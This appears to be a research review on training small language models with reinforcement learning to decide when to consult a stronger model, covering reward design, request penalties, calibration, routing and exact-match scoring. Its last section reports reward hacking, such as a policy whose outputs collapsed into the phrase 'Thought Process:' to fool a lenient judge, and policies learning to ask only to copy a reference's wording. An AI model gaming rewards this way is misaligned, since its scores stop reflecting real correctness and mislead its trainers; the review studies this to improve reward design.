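# Training a model to decide when to ask another model for help: outcome rewards, interaction costs and reward hacking

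## What does it mean for a model to learn when to ask for help?

A small language model can run cheaply on a user's own device, but it knows less and makes more mistakes than a large one. Large models run in data centers, and their providers charge for the text the models read and write. Developers can combine the two by having the small model do the work and letting it ask the large one for help. At each point in a task, the small model either continues alone or asks. Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to make this choice. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score, and the model is adjusted to make whatever scored well more likely.

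The *policy* is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense because at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *helper* is whatever the policy can call during the task. It is usually a stronger and more expensive model, but it can also be a search engine or a person. A *request* is one call to the helper, including the text the policy sends.

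### One attempt, step by step

*Learning to Seek Help* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to know which country their favorite director comes from and mentions that he directed *Titanic*. The small model on the user's device splits the question into who directed *Titanic* and where that person comes from. It is confident that the director is James Cameron, so it handles the first part itself. It cannot answer the second, so it sends a large model the question "Which country is James Cameron from?" The small model then combines the reply, "Canada", with what it already had and answers the user.

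The whole exchange is recorded in one growing text. The policy writes its reasoning between one pair of markers, then writes either a request or a final answer between another pair. When the surrounding software detects the end of a request, it pauses the policy, sends the request to the helper, adds the reply to the text and lets the policy continue. The loop ends when the policy gives an answer or reaches its turn limit. The policy asks for help by writing the marker that opens a request, so training makes it ask more or less often in a given situation by raising or lowering the probability of that marker.

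The helper in this design sees only the policy's request, not the user's question. It can supply the information or reply that the request is too vague and ask for context. The policy then reasons again and may send a fuller message. The training prompt allows the policy to ask any number of times but forbids asking when it can solve the question alone. The prompt cannot specify which questions those are, so the policy has to learn this through training.

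### How scores change the policy

A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer, including all requests and replies. Its *reward* is the score it earns. In question answering, the reward usually starts from *exact match* (EM), which is 1 if the final answer equals a reference answer after light clean-up and 0 otherwise. Most designs for this problem also subtract a penalty for requests.

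It is hard to teach a model when to ask for help by showing it examples, because the right moment depends on what that particular model can do by itself, and whoever writes the examples would have to know this in advance. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to use a search engine, adds that annotated example rollouts are hard to obtain in large numbers and that search is not differentiable, so gradients cannot pass through it. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model using only the score at the end of each attempt.

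*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for using scores to update a policy. The policy attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts' scores. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the *Titanic* question, where a correct answer adds 1 to the score and each request for help subtracts 0.2.

| What the policy does | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
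|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses "United States" without asking | 0 | −0.35 | −0.98 |
| Guesses "Britain" without asking | 0 | −0.35 | −0.98 |
| Asks where Cameron comes from, answers "Canada" | 0.8 | +0.45 | +1.26 |
| Asks who directed the film, then where he comes from, answers "Canada" | 0.6 | +0.25 | +0.70 |

The mean reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. The last column shows each rollout's *advantage*. The update makes the tokens in the two asking rollouts more probable and the tokens in the two guesses less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The rollout with one request is reinforced more than the rollout with two, so over many such questions the policy gradually learns to ask only for what it lacks.

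Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, even a tiny penalty discourages asking as strongly as a large one when every attempt succeeds but only some use a request. Suppose all four attempts at an easier question are correct, two without a request and two with one. With a penalty of 0.2 per request, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are +1 for the attempts without a request and −1 for those with one. A penalty of 0.02 would give the same advantages. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

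Real groups are larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO tends to run with many samples because it judges each rollout only against the others in its group. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network to predict the reward and judges each rollout against that prediction. Jin and colleagues tried both. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. Zeng and colleagues used a third algorithm, VAPO, which also learns to predict the reward, so training a model to decide when to ask for help doesn't require GRPO.

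Every version needs some variety in the attempts, because a policy that never writes a well-formed request can never earn a reward for one. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in a warm-up stage. Commands for calling the large model are inserted at random places in text that the small model has written, and the small model is fine-tuned on the result. This teaches it how to write a request but not when to make one, which it then learns through GRPO.

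### Leaving out the helper's words

A rollout contains text from both the policy and the helper, but only the policy is being trained. If the update covered the helper's reply, it would push the policy toward producing such replies itself, which has little to do with knowing when to ask. Trainers therefore *mask* the reply, so that only tokens the policy generated count toward the training loss. The reply stays in the policy's context, so the policy can still use it. In the example, the word "Canada" counts toward the loss in the final answer but not in the helper's message.

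Jin and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model using PPO, with and without masking outside text. Exact match averaged over seven question-answering datasets was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without. The usual explanation is that outside text disturbs training because the policy did not choose it. That explanation may be incomplete, because masking also improved performance in *SSRL* (2025), where the model writes its own "search results" from memory.

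### Rewards for the result and rewards for steps

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result of a rollout. With such a reward, the GRPO of *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. In the fourth rollout in the table, the needless request about who directed the film therefore receives an advantage of +0.70, the same as the useful request that follows. Only the comparison with the more efficient third rollout discourages the needless request, and that comparison requires both kinds of rollout to occur in the same group.

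A *process reward* scores a single step, such as one request, whatever the final result. *DeepSeekMath* also defines a process version of its method, in which a separately trained model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the current step and all later ones. This version did better than the outcome version on two mathematics benchmarks, but it requires a person or another model to judge the steps. Jin and colleagues avoided this complexity by rewarding only a correct final answer. Zeng and colleagues added a small process element by deducting a point when the helper sends a request back for more context. Either kind of reward can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

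### Routers, cascades and fixed pipelines

Before engineers trained models to ask for help, they divided work between small and large models in other ways. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys the two main ones. A *router* picks one model for each question, in most designs before any model has started work. A *cascade* runs a small model first, estimates the quality of its answer, and calls a larger model if the answer looks insufficient. A *fixed pipeline* calls the large model every time. In PAPILLON, a fixed pipeline that Zeng and colleagues use for comparison, the small model rewrites the user's question, sends it to the large model, and composes an answer from the reply, even when the question is easy.

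A router would send the whole *Titanic* question to one model. The small model would have to guess the country, while the large model would also do the part that the small model could have done. A cascade would let the small model guess, then hand the whole question to the large model if its quality check caught the error. The pipeline would call the large model for this question, but also for questions the small model could easily answer alone. A policy that has learned to ask would request only the country from the large model.

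According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a single-step router can choose freely among models but cannot revise its choice after seeing an answer, while a conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but cannot freely choose the next model. Huang and colleagues criticize both as "all-or-nothing" because the whole task moves to the large model even when the small one could have handled most of the steps. In their system, the small model can call the large one mid-sentence and specifies how many tokens the large model should generate before the small one resumes.

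Moslem and Kelleher treat a router as a separate layer from the models it chooses among. In learned asking, the same network does the work and decides whether to ask for help, so it can use what it has found partway through a problem when deciding. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) questions whether this is an advantage, citing evidence that language models are bad at locating their own errors and that their stated confidence is unreliable. It leaves both models unchanged and trains a small separate controller that uses outward signs such as error messages, the stage of the task and whether advice has already come in. It also argues that uncertainty is the wrong thing to measure, because a struggling model may recover unaided and a confident one may need advice. That second argument applies equally to a policy that decides for itself, and it is a reason to train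 on results instead of expressions of doubt.

The names of systems in this literature don't reliably indicate what kind of system they are. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) and *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both use "router" for a language model that can answer by itself or call other models along the way. Under the definitions above, such a model is a policy with helpers.

### Where the idea came from

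The notion that advice is scarce and that its timing matters is older than large language models. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a teacher program that had mastered a game and could advise a student program a fixed number of times. Their tasks were Pac-Man and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The simplest teacher spent its whole budget on the first situations the student met. A more careful one saved its advice for situations where the choice of action made a large difference. It measured the importance of a situation *s* as

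I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the teacher's estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in *s*. If all actions lead to the same reward, the importance is zero and advice would be wasted. Other teachers spoke up only when the student was about to make a mistake. The same amount of advice, given at different moments, had different effects on learning. In this work, however, the teacher chose the moment, and the advice served to speed up the student's training. It was not there to rescue a task in hand.

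*Search-R1* (March 2025) let a language model decide when to search and rewarded it only for correct answers. Searching carried no penalty, and the number of searches rose during training. Three months later, Zhang, Feng and You built *Router-R1* on the same code, replacing the search engine with a pool of language models. Their policy could make up to four calls per question, choosing which model to call each time, and they added a reward term based on the price of the called model's output.

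Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) announced a commercial tool that lets a cheaper model, the executor, run a task from start to finish and consult the company's more capable Opus model when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably resolve. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and never acts on the task itself. According to the company's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the executor's request is always empty because the server forwards the entire transcript. The executor therefore chooses when to ask but not what to ask. Developers can influence the timing through prompts and cap the number of consultations, as the fixed advice budget of 2013 did.

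### Why the timing matters

The first reason for a model to ask another for help is to save money. In experiments by Sowietzki and colleagues on software engineering tasks, the cheap model alone solved 18% for $11.48 and the expensive one alone solved 62% for $45.90. Most people running such systems would like a success rate near the expensive model's at a cost near the cheap model's. Anthropic reports that its small Haiku model scored 41.2% on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, with an Opus advisor, against 19.7% without. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than the mid-priced Sonnet model working alone, but it cost 85% less per task.

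Privacy is another reason to ask selectively. In Zeng and colleagues' design, the policy writes its own requests, so the user's words stay on the device. For example, a request about James Cameron's country doesn't reveal anyone's favorite director. A system that forwards whole questions to the cloud, or a tool that sends the full transcript to the advisor, doesn't offer this protection because it exposes whatever the text contains.

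When a model should ask for help but doesn't, its mistake can go unnoticed because it returns a guess in the same form as a correct answer. Zeng and colleagues show a related failure on a question involving the director of the 2005 film *Runaway*. The policy asked who the director was, and the helper, unsure which film was meant, requested more context. The policy then supplied the wrong name itself, Kang Je-gyu, and based its next request on it. The mistake carried through to the helper's reply and the final answer, even though the policy had sent two requests.

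Models in deployed products also fail to ask for help. Anthropic warns developers that executors tend to consult the advisor too seldom on coding tasks. In its internal tests with Haiku 4.5, a short reminder to executors that had not yet asked raised the share of tasks passed by about 7 percentage points, so asking could have avoided some of the earlier failures. The same reminder slightly lowered the pass rates of Opus executors. On workloads where the first consultation normally came at the seventh turn or later, pass rates fell by 3 to 4 points when a reminder came before the second turn. Anthropic attributes this to early calls, made before the executor has studied the problem, which can take the place of better calls later.

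## When is asking worth its price?

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each request costs *c*, its price on the same scale. At a given point in a task, the policy has a chance *p* of ending with a correct answer if it carries on alone, and a chance *q* if it asks for help first. Carrying on earns *p* on average. Asking earns *q* − *c*, because the policy pays for the request whether or not the answer turns out right. The policy should therefore ask when

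q − p > c.

At a price of 0.1, a request has to raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no rule does better than this one in a cascade of two classifiers, where *q* is the larger model's chance of being right. They also showed that a wrong decision loses the difference between *q* − *p* and *c*, so mistakes on close calls lose little. As long as help does no harm, a useless request loses at most *c*, while failing to ask when help was needed can lose almost the whole reward.

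In learned asking, *q* is harder to estimate than in a cascade. The policy still writes the final answer, so *q* depends on how well it phrases the request and uses the reply, as well as on what the helper knows. In a long task, the policy may also ask again later, so the comparison is between asking now and not asking now, and *p* and *q* become expected rewards after subtracting the penalties for any later requests. Some reward designs penalize requests only in successful attempts, which shifts the threshold because requests in failed attempts carry no penalty.

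### Four kinds of task

The figures in this table are invented and assume a penalty of 0.1 per request. The second column gives the policy's confidence in its current answer, which can differ from its chance of finishing with a correct one.

| Task | Confidence now | p (alone) | q (with help) | Gain | Gain minus price | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | −0.07 | Carry on |
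| The helper can rescue it | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 | +0.60 | Ask |
| Neither model can solve it | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.08 | Carry on |
| Unsure now, will recover alone | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Carry on |

A policy that asked whenever its confidence fell below 0.5 would ask on three of these tasks, and two of the three requests would lower its net reward. If the four kinds of task were equally common, it would average 0.61 per task, compared with 0.64 for the best rule, 0.59 for always asking and 0.49 for never asking. Confidence is useful here because it identifies the rescue. But low confidence is at most a sign that *p* is low. On the hopeless task *q* is low too, and on the last task *p* is higher than the policy's current confidence suggests.

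Hopeless tasks can be common. Neither the cheap model nor the expensive one could solve 15 of the 50 Terminal-Bench tasks (jobs done through a computer's command line) on which Sowietzki and colleagues tested their controller. *MTRouter* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on the last kind of task. It describes a router that picks a model at every turn and that learned from logged attempts to predict the final outcome. This router switched models less often than earlier multi-turn routers and tolerated temporary errors better.

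The best choice also depends on the penalty for asking. If the penalty is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the policy should ask on the easy task and on the one it would probably solve alone, while asking and not asking become equally good on the hopeless task.

### A price in place of a budget

People who run these systems usually know how much they can spend, but not how large a penalty to put on each request, as a fraction of the reward for a correct answer. The two are linked because the penalty determines how many requests are worth making. Suppose help would raise the chance of success on five tasks by 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01, and the budget allows two requests. The best choice is to ask on the first two tasks. A model that asks only when the gain exceeds the penalty makes the same choice, without counting requests, if the penalty is between 0.20 and 0.40. If the budget allows three requests,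 the penalty should be between 0.05 and 0.20.

The general version uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a limit into a charge. Let *Y* be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, *N* the number of requests, and *B* the number allowed per task on average. The aim is to maximize the expected value of *Y* while keeping the expected value of *N* at or below *B*. The Lagrangian is

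E[Y] − κ(E[N] − B),

where κ is the multiplier. For a fixed κ, the term κB is the same for every policy, so it can be dropped. That leaves E[Y] − κE[N], which is the expected outcome minus a fixed price κ for each request.

Sowietzki and colleagues use this argument to justify the reward for their controller, ARIA. They set the penalty per request to κ = λc̄/Δ, where c̄ is the average dollar cost of one consultation and Δ is the average spending per task when the system consults at every opportunity. λ is then roughly the total penalty for consulting at every opportunity, as a fraction of the reward for solving a task. On their software engineering tasks, c̄ was $0.049 and Δ was $0.166. With λ at 0.10, the penalty per request was 0.029, and on their other two benchmarks it was 0.024 and 0.019. A consultation therefore made up for its penalty if it raised the chance of success by two or three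 percentage points. On the software engineering tasks, deducting 0.029 of a solved task for $0.049 of advice values a solved task at about $1.66.

A fixed price keeps spending within a budget only on average, and only while the mix of tasks stays the same. If the tasks change so that help is worth more, the same price leads to more requests. Sowietzki and colleagues note that their Terminal-Bench training set excludes tasks that neither model had solved, while their test set includes them. This difference may make the controller consult more often in testing. They also cap consultations at four per task, but the controller isn't shown how many remain, so it can't deliberately save the last one for a better moment.

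### Rejection, and when confidence is enough

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can refuse to classify an item at a fixed penalty, and showed how the system's error rate relates to its rejection rate. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of *c*, the system should refuse when the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − *c*. This is the rule for asking with *q* set to 1, as if the helper were always right, because a rejected item can't count as an error. Only *p* then varies from item to item, so the system can decide from its confidence alone.

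The resulting method is to train a classifier, treat its output as a confidence score and set a threshold by hand. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) describes this as one of the field's two main approaches. *Learning with Rejection* (2016), by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, instead trained a separate function to decide when to reject. Sowietzki and colleagues cite that paper as a precedent for applying a constant penalty per intervention.

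Real helpers make mistakes, which a confidence threshold ignores. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, this loses nothing if sorting tasks by *p*, the model's own chance of being right, puts them in the same order as sorting them by *p* − *q*, where *q* is the helper's chance. This holds, for example, when the helper is equally reliable on every task. If the helper is right 90% of the time on every task and each request deducts 0.1 from the reward, the policy should ask whenever its own chance is below 0.8.

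The confidence-threshold shortcut fails when the helper is a specialist. Suppose the policy has a 30% chance on a law question and a 60% chance on a chemistry question, while the helper has 20% and 95%. The threshold sends the law question to the helper first, which lowers the chance of success by 10 points, and may miss a gain of 35 points on the chemistry question. Wrong reference answers cause a similar problem, because both models score badly on mislabeled items and the threshold requests help that cannot improve the score. A change in the type of task can also cause failure by making the first model's confidence unreliable. In all three settings, Jitkrittum and colleagues got better results from a small additional model. Two of their three versions trained it to predict the difference between the two classifiers' performance, which is the quantity in the rule, and the other trained it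 to predict the second classifier's confidence.

### Training a model to report its own chances

How well a confidence threshold works depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make that confidence more accurate. In their system, COREA, a 7-billion-parameter model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right. If that probability is below a threshold, a 32-billion-parameter model answers the original question instead. Before training, the small model gave nearly all its answers a confidence close to 1.

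During training, each attempt earns a point for a correct answer, up to a point for following the format, and a confidence reward of −|p̂ − y|, where *y* is the stated confidence and p̂ is the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were correct. If six of the eight were correct, stating 0.75 earns the highest confidence reward, even in the two attempts that got the answer wrong. The model thus learns to report its solo success rate, which is the *p* of the rule. In theory, scoring each attempt's confidence against that attempt's own result, with the same distance measure, would encourage exaggeration, because a model with a 75% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by always stating 1. In practice, that version worked almost as well.

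Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Training reduced it from 0.45 to 0.12, averaged over all the test sets. A model trained only to answer correctly became more accurate too, but its calibration error was still 0.30, and its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. It sent only 1% of a set of 500 math problems to the large model, and the system's accuracy was 11.4 points below that of the large model alone. COREA sent 60% of the same problems to the large model and came within 1.5 points of its accuracy.

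The savings were modest, at 6.7% on those problems, 21.5% on other math sets and 16.8% on science and common-sense questions. One reason is that the small model's attempt adds to the cost even when the cascade discards it. A variant with a different confidence reward sent 72.5% of the 500 problems to the large model and cost 2.5% more than using the large model for everything. Zhang and colleagues note that a wider gap in size between the models would probably increase the savings.

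COREA's threshold for the 500 problems was 0.69, the large model's overall success rate. Under the rule for asking, this is the right threshold if the large model is equally likely to solve every problem and requests carry no penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 per request, it would be 0.59. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduced costs by a further 14% and accuracy by 0.6 points, and many operators would prefer that setting. No threshold can separate problems that only the large model would solve from problems that neither model would solve, because the training target is *p*, which contains no information about *q*. COREA does avoid unnecessary requests triggered by passing doubts, since the small model states its confidence only after it has finished.

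### Difficulty that shows only after work begins

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Router* that finishing an attempt at a software repair is an expensive way to find out that the task is hard, but that the task description may not contain enough information to tell earlier. Similar bug reports can require fixing a small typo or changing several modules.

Suppose half the reports turn out to be typos, which the cheap model fixes 90% of the time, and half need larger changes, which it manages 10% of the time. The strong model fixes 90% of both. A fix earns a reward of 1, and handing a task over subtracts 0.3. Based on the report alone, the cheap model has a 50% chance of success, so handing over adds 0.4 to the expected reward before the deduction. That is more than 0.3, so the best choice is to hand over every task, for an average reward of 0.6. A router that could distinguish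 the two kinds of task after a few turns of work would leave the typos with the cheap model and earn 0.9 on them and 0.6 on the rest, an average of 0.75. Those extra turns would be worthwhile if they reduced the reward by less than 0.15 per task.

In their system, the cheap model works for up to four turns. A 7-billion-parameter predictor then reads the transcript and estimates whether the cheap model will succeed. If the estimate is too low, the strong model starts again from the original report, because showing it the cheap model's reasoning can pass on that model's mistakes. The full version of their rule hands over when

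r₂ − r₁ > λ(c₂ − c₁ + Kc),

where r₁ and r₂ are the estimated success rates of the cheap and strong models, c₁ and c₂ are their costs for a whole task, and *Kc* is the cost of the *K* turns already taken. The setting λ converts dollars into chances of success. The price of a request here is the extra money that handing over would cost from this point on. Work already done makes it cheaper to let the cheap model finish, so it raises the bar for handing over. For their experiments, however, Son and colleagues treated the strong model's success rate as constant, which turns the rule back into a threshold on the cheap model's chances.

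They also proved that the best decision based on a partial attempt is never worse than the best decision based on the description alone, because a decision-maker can ignore the extra information. The proof applies to ideal decisions, not to a trained predictor, and doesn't count the cost of the exploratory turns.

Their experiments suggest that the approach can help but isn't reliable yet. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 62.4% for $22.60 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% for $391.30, so sending every task to Gemini would cost about $9 per additional task solved. Son and colleagues scored routers on the whole curve of tasks solved against money spent, where 1 means matching the strong model's success at the cheap model's cost. On 100 held-out issues, reading two turns of work raised the score from 0.627 to 0.780, yet the predictor was no better at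 telling whether the cheap model would succeed. It may have become better at finding tasks where the two models differ, which is what the rule requires. On artificial bugs, with GPT-5-mini as the cheap model, reading the partial attempt made routing worse, which they attribute to differences between the validation and test repositories.

At some thresholds, the combined system solved more issues than the strong model alone. This is possible because the cheap model solves some issues that the strong model doesn't. Handing those issues over lowers the chance of success, so it isn't worth doing even if it's free.

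### Measuring what help adds

COREA and SWE-Router estimate the policy's chances of success and take the helper's as given. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, measured the effect of help on the policy's chances. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning and had it continue several times from the same point. The *value* of that point, V(s), is the share of continuations that end in the correct answer. V(s) estimates *p* when nothing is added, and when a useful hint is inserted it estimates what *q* would be if the helper gave a good reply.

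They distinguished two reasons for getting stuck. At an *execution bottleneck*, the model can reach the answer by itself, but not reliably. At a *knowledge bottleneck*, it lacks information that more thinking won't reliably supply. In practice, they classed a point as an execution bottleneck if at least one of eight continuations succeeded and as a knowledge bottleneck if none did.

The experiments covered eight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For each model, the researchers kept only questions that it solved in between 25% and 75% of 16 attempts. They first studied doubt that the models expressed unprompted. At about 13,400 points where a model had written a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "maybe", they compared eight continuations after the word with eight in which the model could not use any of nine such words.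 Small models often expressed doubt, but it improved their answers less than it improved those of larger models. It helped mostly where the model could already reach the right answer. A small model that hedges is therefore not necessarily about to correct itself, and its hedging is a poor signal for when to ask for help.

A further 57,000 continuations, for a total of 272,000, tested outside information. The researchers took failed attempts, cut them off at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length, and added one of three texts:

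- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check";
- a relevant hint from a much stronger model, which had solved the problem but was told not to give away the answer;
- a hint written for an unrelated problem.

At knowledge bottlenecks, unrelated hints helped little, prompts to reconsider helped modestly, and relevant hints helped much more. So the benefit came from the content of the hint, not from the interruption or the extra text. Knowledge bottlenecks were considerably more common in science than in mathematics.

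Smaller models gained less from relevant hints than larger ones did. The largest model in each family also gained more than the next smaller one on the problems they shared. It seemed to be an exception only because it was tested on a different, harder set of leftover problems. So the models that most need help often use it worst. In terms of the rule, a weaker policy has a lower *p*, but its *q* may be lower too, so a request that is worthwhile for a larger model may not be for a smaller one.

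Eight continuations are a rough test of whether a model can reach an answer, because a model with a 5% chance of success each time would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. When Lee and colleagues drew 64 new continuations from each of 160 points, 28 of the 76 points with no success in the first eight had at least one by the end. Relevant hints still helped much more than prompts to reconsider at those 28 points, so the main finding holds. The hints are a more serious limitation because their author had seen the whole problem and worked out a solution, whereas a helper in use may see only a short question from the policy. An ordinary request would therefore probably bring smaller gains than those measured.

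In a medical case, the model that Lee and colleagues went on to train asked what causes a certain anemia in patients with mechanical heart valves. The reply mentioned leakage around the valve, and the number of successful continuations rose from zero to seven out of eight. In a physics problem, the model had calculated an implausibly small torque and asked for the correct drag formula for a cylinder. Successes rose from two to all eight. The physics problem counts as an execution bottleneck because two continuations had succeeded without help, yet the request still raised the success rate by 75 percentage points, far more than any reasonable price for asking. Whether to ask depends on how much the request would raise the chance of success, and the type of bottleneck is only a guide to that.

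Sowietzki and colleagues estimated the gain from real consultations in longer tasks. Their controller made some of its choices at random during training, so they could compare outcomes with and without advice in similar situations. The largest gain on software tasks came when the cheap model was about to submit its work, had seen no errors and had not yet consulted the advisor. Advice at that point raised the estimated chance of success by 54 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 85. A system that asked only after visible trouble would not have asked then. After an error in the middle of a task, when the model had already received advice, a further consultation made the next step 35 points less likely to run cleanly. It raised the estimated chance of final success by 23 points, though the interval included zero. The advice may have created extra work before it helped, in which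 case a reward based on the next step alone would have discouraged a useful request.

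## How is the final answer scored, and what does exact match miss?

The rule for asking compares two probabilities of ending with a correct answer. In training, though, the reward depends on whether a checker accepts the answer. In question answering the checker is usually exact match (EM), so training rewards the policy for reproducing a reference answer. Where the probability of doing that differs from the probability of being correct, the policy can learn to ask in the wrong places.

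EM standardizes the policy's answer and the reference before comparing them. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) converts both to lower case and removes punctuation. Most versions also drop articles ("a", "an", "the") and extra spaces, so "The Beatles." matches "beatles". Many question sets list several accepted answers, such as "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia" for the birthplace of Henry VIII, and matching any of them earns the full reward.

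### Five answers

The second and third cases below come from *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The others are invented.

| Case | Question | Reference | Policy's answer | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean hit | Which country is James Cameron from? | Canada | canada. | 1 |
| Correct paraphrase | Who did Ares side with? | the Trojan side | Trojans | 0 |
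| Right number, other format | How long is the river? | 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | 0 |
| Lucky guess | Were the two directors born in the same country? | yes | Yes | 1 |
| Right answer, bad reasoning | Which country is the director of *Titanic* from? | Canada | Canada | 1 |

The paraphrase and the river length are *false negatives*, correct answers that the checker rejects. In the last case, the policy mistakes Denis Villeneuve for the director of *Titanic*, but its answer is still correct because Villeneuve is also Canadian. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, calls such an answer a *false positive* only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. EM has no access to the reasoning. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search agent can earn the full reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning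 never depended on what it retrieved.

Small details of the clean-up can change the score. If the code deletes commas, "56,000" matches the reference "56000", but if it replaces them with spaces, the answer becomes "56 000" and fails. Wan and colleagues report a score of 0 for this pair, and also for "Eddie Redmayne", because the reference was typed "eddieredmayne".

### Why trainers use it anyway

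EM takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer the same score. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, give similar reasons for scoring their chemistry model with a program instead of a judge. EM is still in regular use. Zeng and colleagues use it as the quality part of their reward for learning to ask, and *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) uses it as the only reward for a search agent, so a search affects the reward only through the final answer.

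Exact match is also harder to game than a language model acting as judge, which can approve a response that contains no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon, and a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Exact match would reject these outputs because they don't match the reference answer. A policy can still earn the reward by guessing the reference answer, so the paper on PRIME, a method for training reasoning models, goes too far in calling exact match unhackable.

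### How scoring errors change the decision to ask

Let ρ⁻ be the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A policy that is right with probability *p* then scores, on average,

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) p.

If the checker's error rates, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, are the same with and without help, the gain from asking shrinks from q − p to J(q − p), where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Gupta and Joshi use *J* to describe how much of the learning signal remains when the checker makes errors. With this smaller gain, the policy learns to ask when q − p > c/J, where c is the penalty for asking. If the checker rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a penalty of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.14, so the policy asks slightly less often than it should.

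Checker errors can do more damage when their rate differs between solo and assisted answers. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time alone and 92% with help, so with a penalty of 0.1 per request it should answer alone. Suppose also that the checker rejects 30% of its correct solo answers because their wording differs from the reference, but only 10% of its correct assisted answers, because the helper tends to supply the standard name. The scored success rates are then 0.63 and 0.83. Asking appears to add 20 percentage points instead of 2, so the policy learns to ask for help just to get the standard wording. The reverse can happen if the helper replies in long sentences and the policy copies them. EM then rejects correct answers, and useful help appears to add nothing.

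Lucky guesses make asking look less useful. A policy that knows nothing about a yes-or-no question still scores 0.5 on average, so a helper that is right 95% of the time adds only 0.45. That is the true gain in the share of correct answers, but a lucky guess is misleading when a trainer treats one solo attempt as proof of ability. Zeng and colleagues classify a question as easy if the policy answers it correctly without outside information. Any request on an easy question incurs the full penalty, while on a hard question the penalty grows with the number of requests. The label can therefore be wrong after one lucky guess or one correct answer that is scored as zero. Basing the label on several attempts would help, because a policy that guesses at random has only a 1 in 256 chance of getting a yes-or-no question right eight times in a row.

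In GRPO, a false negative can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the question about Ares, with a penalty of 0.2 per request. In two attempts it guesses "the Greeks", and in the other two it asks the helper and answers "Trojans". EM gives all four answers a 0, so the rewards are 0, 0, −0.2 and −0.2, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes asking less likely, although the policy was correct only when it asked. An accurate checker would have given rewards of 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8 and the opposite advantages.

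The size of these effects in practice is unknown. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification in agent tasks, only audits of the checkers.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

Most of the measurements come from mathematics, where the checkers are usually more forgiving than EM because they recognize some equivalent formulas. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of these checkers on answers from several models. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they recognized only 86% of the correct answers, and in general science less than 60%. They also recognized a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to compare. A fixed checker may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers from better policies.

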